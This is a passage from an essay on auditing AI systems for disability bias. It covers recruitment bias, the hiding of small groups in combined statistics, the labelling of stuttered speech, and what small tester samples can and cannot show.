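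Recruitment may also affect how accurate a question seems. The ACS-6 missed 19.5% of participants in the 2019 Kansas survey, which also recruited through Mechanical Turk, but about 11% in the later survey. The surveys differed in other ways, including their broad questions and age limits, so recruitment may explain only part of the difference. An auditor who applied the lower figure to a general user base could still badly underestimate how many people the questions miss.

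A sensible compromise is to use a general panel for the main comparison and recruit people with rarer disabilities through organizations. The auditor should record where each person came from and report results separately for each source. If error rates for people who stutter are similar whether they came from the panel or a support group, recruitment bias is less of a worry. Online panels are also biased, as Rennane and Morris acknowledge, because they underrepresent people who find the internet hard to use.

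### Does grouping disabled people hide the harm?

Trewin (2018) argues in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that a combined disabled group can conceal discrimination against some of its members, but that there is rarely enough data to examine smaller groups separately. Trewin imagines 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 interviews. Five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and an inaccessible online test slows them down so much that the system never selects them.

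The arithmetic supports both parts of the objection. If the system treated everyone alike, it would choose one disabled applicant on average. If it excluded those five, the average would fall to about 0.9, a drop no audit could detect in a shortlist of 20. Looking at the five separately doesn't help, since even a fair system would have a 90% chance of selecting none of them.

Combining several rounds of hiring would help with this problem if the tool stayed the same. An auditor could also examine the test that precedes the shortlist, because it records how long each answer took rather than only a yes or no for each person. If the five screen reader and magnifier users took three times as long as everyone else, the auditor would have reason to suspect the test even though the selection rates were uninformative.

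Trewin and colleagues prefer individual fairness, a different standard that requires a system to treat similar people similarly. An auditor could compare applicants with the same experience and test scores without asking anyone about disability. But this comparison can miss unfairness in the measures used to decide who is similar. If an inaccessible test gave a blind applicant a low score, a system that treated that applicant like everyone else with the same score would still pass the audit.

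### Are fixed categories part of the problem?

Tang and colleagues object to any rigid classification of disability. They argue that disability depends on the setting and that nondisabled people too often decide how to label disabled people's experiences. Stuttering, for example, changes with the listener, the purpose and the place, yet most collections of stuttered speech come from laboratory tasks such as reading aloud. In one widely cited collection, annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels in more than 25% of the clips.

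That figure doesn't show which labels were right. The annotators who stutter drew on breathing and speed as well as sound, and they may have noticed moments of stuttering that other listeners missed. They may also have applied a different definition. An auditor could still use the original labels to study which sounds confuse a speech recognizer, but shouldn't treat them as a record of what the speakers experienced.

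An audit still needs groups, because without them a company could dismiss every complaint as one person's unusual experience. Tang and colleagues themselves call for detailed audits of speech systems. They note that captions may include invented words when people often repeat sounds, while voice assistants may cut off people who have more blocks, or silent stoppages. Grouping users by these patterns would show a developer what to fix without treating everyone who stutters as alike.

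The user test can address the objection in other ways. Participants could give voice commands and hold an unscripted conversation. The nonprofit AImpower.org, where three of the paper's four authors work, collects stuttered speech this way. Participants could also check how the auditor has labeled their recordings. This check should be optional and paid, because reviewing one's own stuttering can be distressing.

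### When there are too few people to count

For some disabilities, no realistic sample will be large enough. Trewin and colleagues describe a wheelchair user who moves backward by pushing with their feet. A self-driving car has to recognize this person, but a survey of 44,000 people might not include anyone else who moves that way. Trewin and colleagues recommend identifying such people at the start of a project, writing test cases with them, and stating in advance what the system should do in each.

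Disabled testers can find common failures quickly. If a barrier affects half of the blind people who use a product, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five blind testers will encounter it. If it affects one in ten, the chance falls to 41%. These figures are for randomly selected testers. Experienced testers may find more problems because they know where to look.

A test without failures shows much less. Even if all five testers complete a task, the true failure rate among blind users could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor should report what the testers tried and what went wrong, rather than a success rate of 100%.

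Testers' opinions can also make a system look better than it is. Tang and colleagues cite the deaf scholar De Meulder, who observes that many deaf people have put up with poor interpreting all their lives and may regard a computer-generated signer as one more style to get used to. A test should therefore check how much of the signing people understood, as well as whether they found it acceptable.
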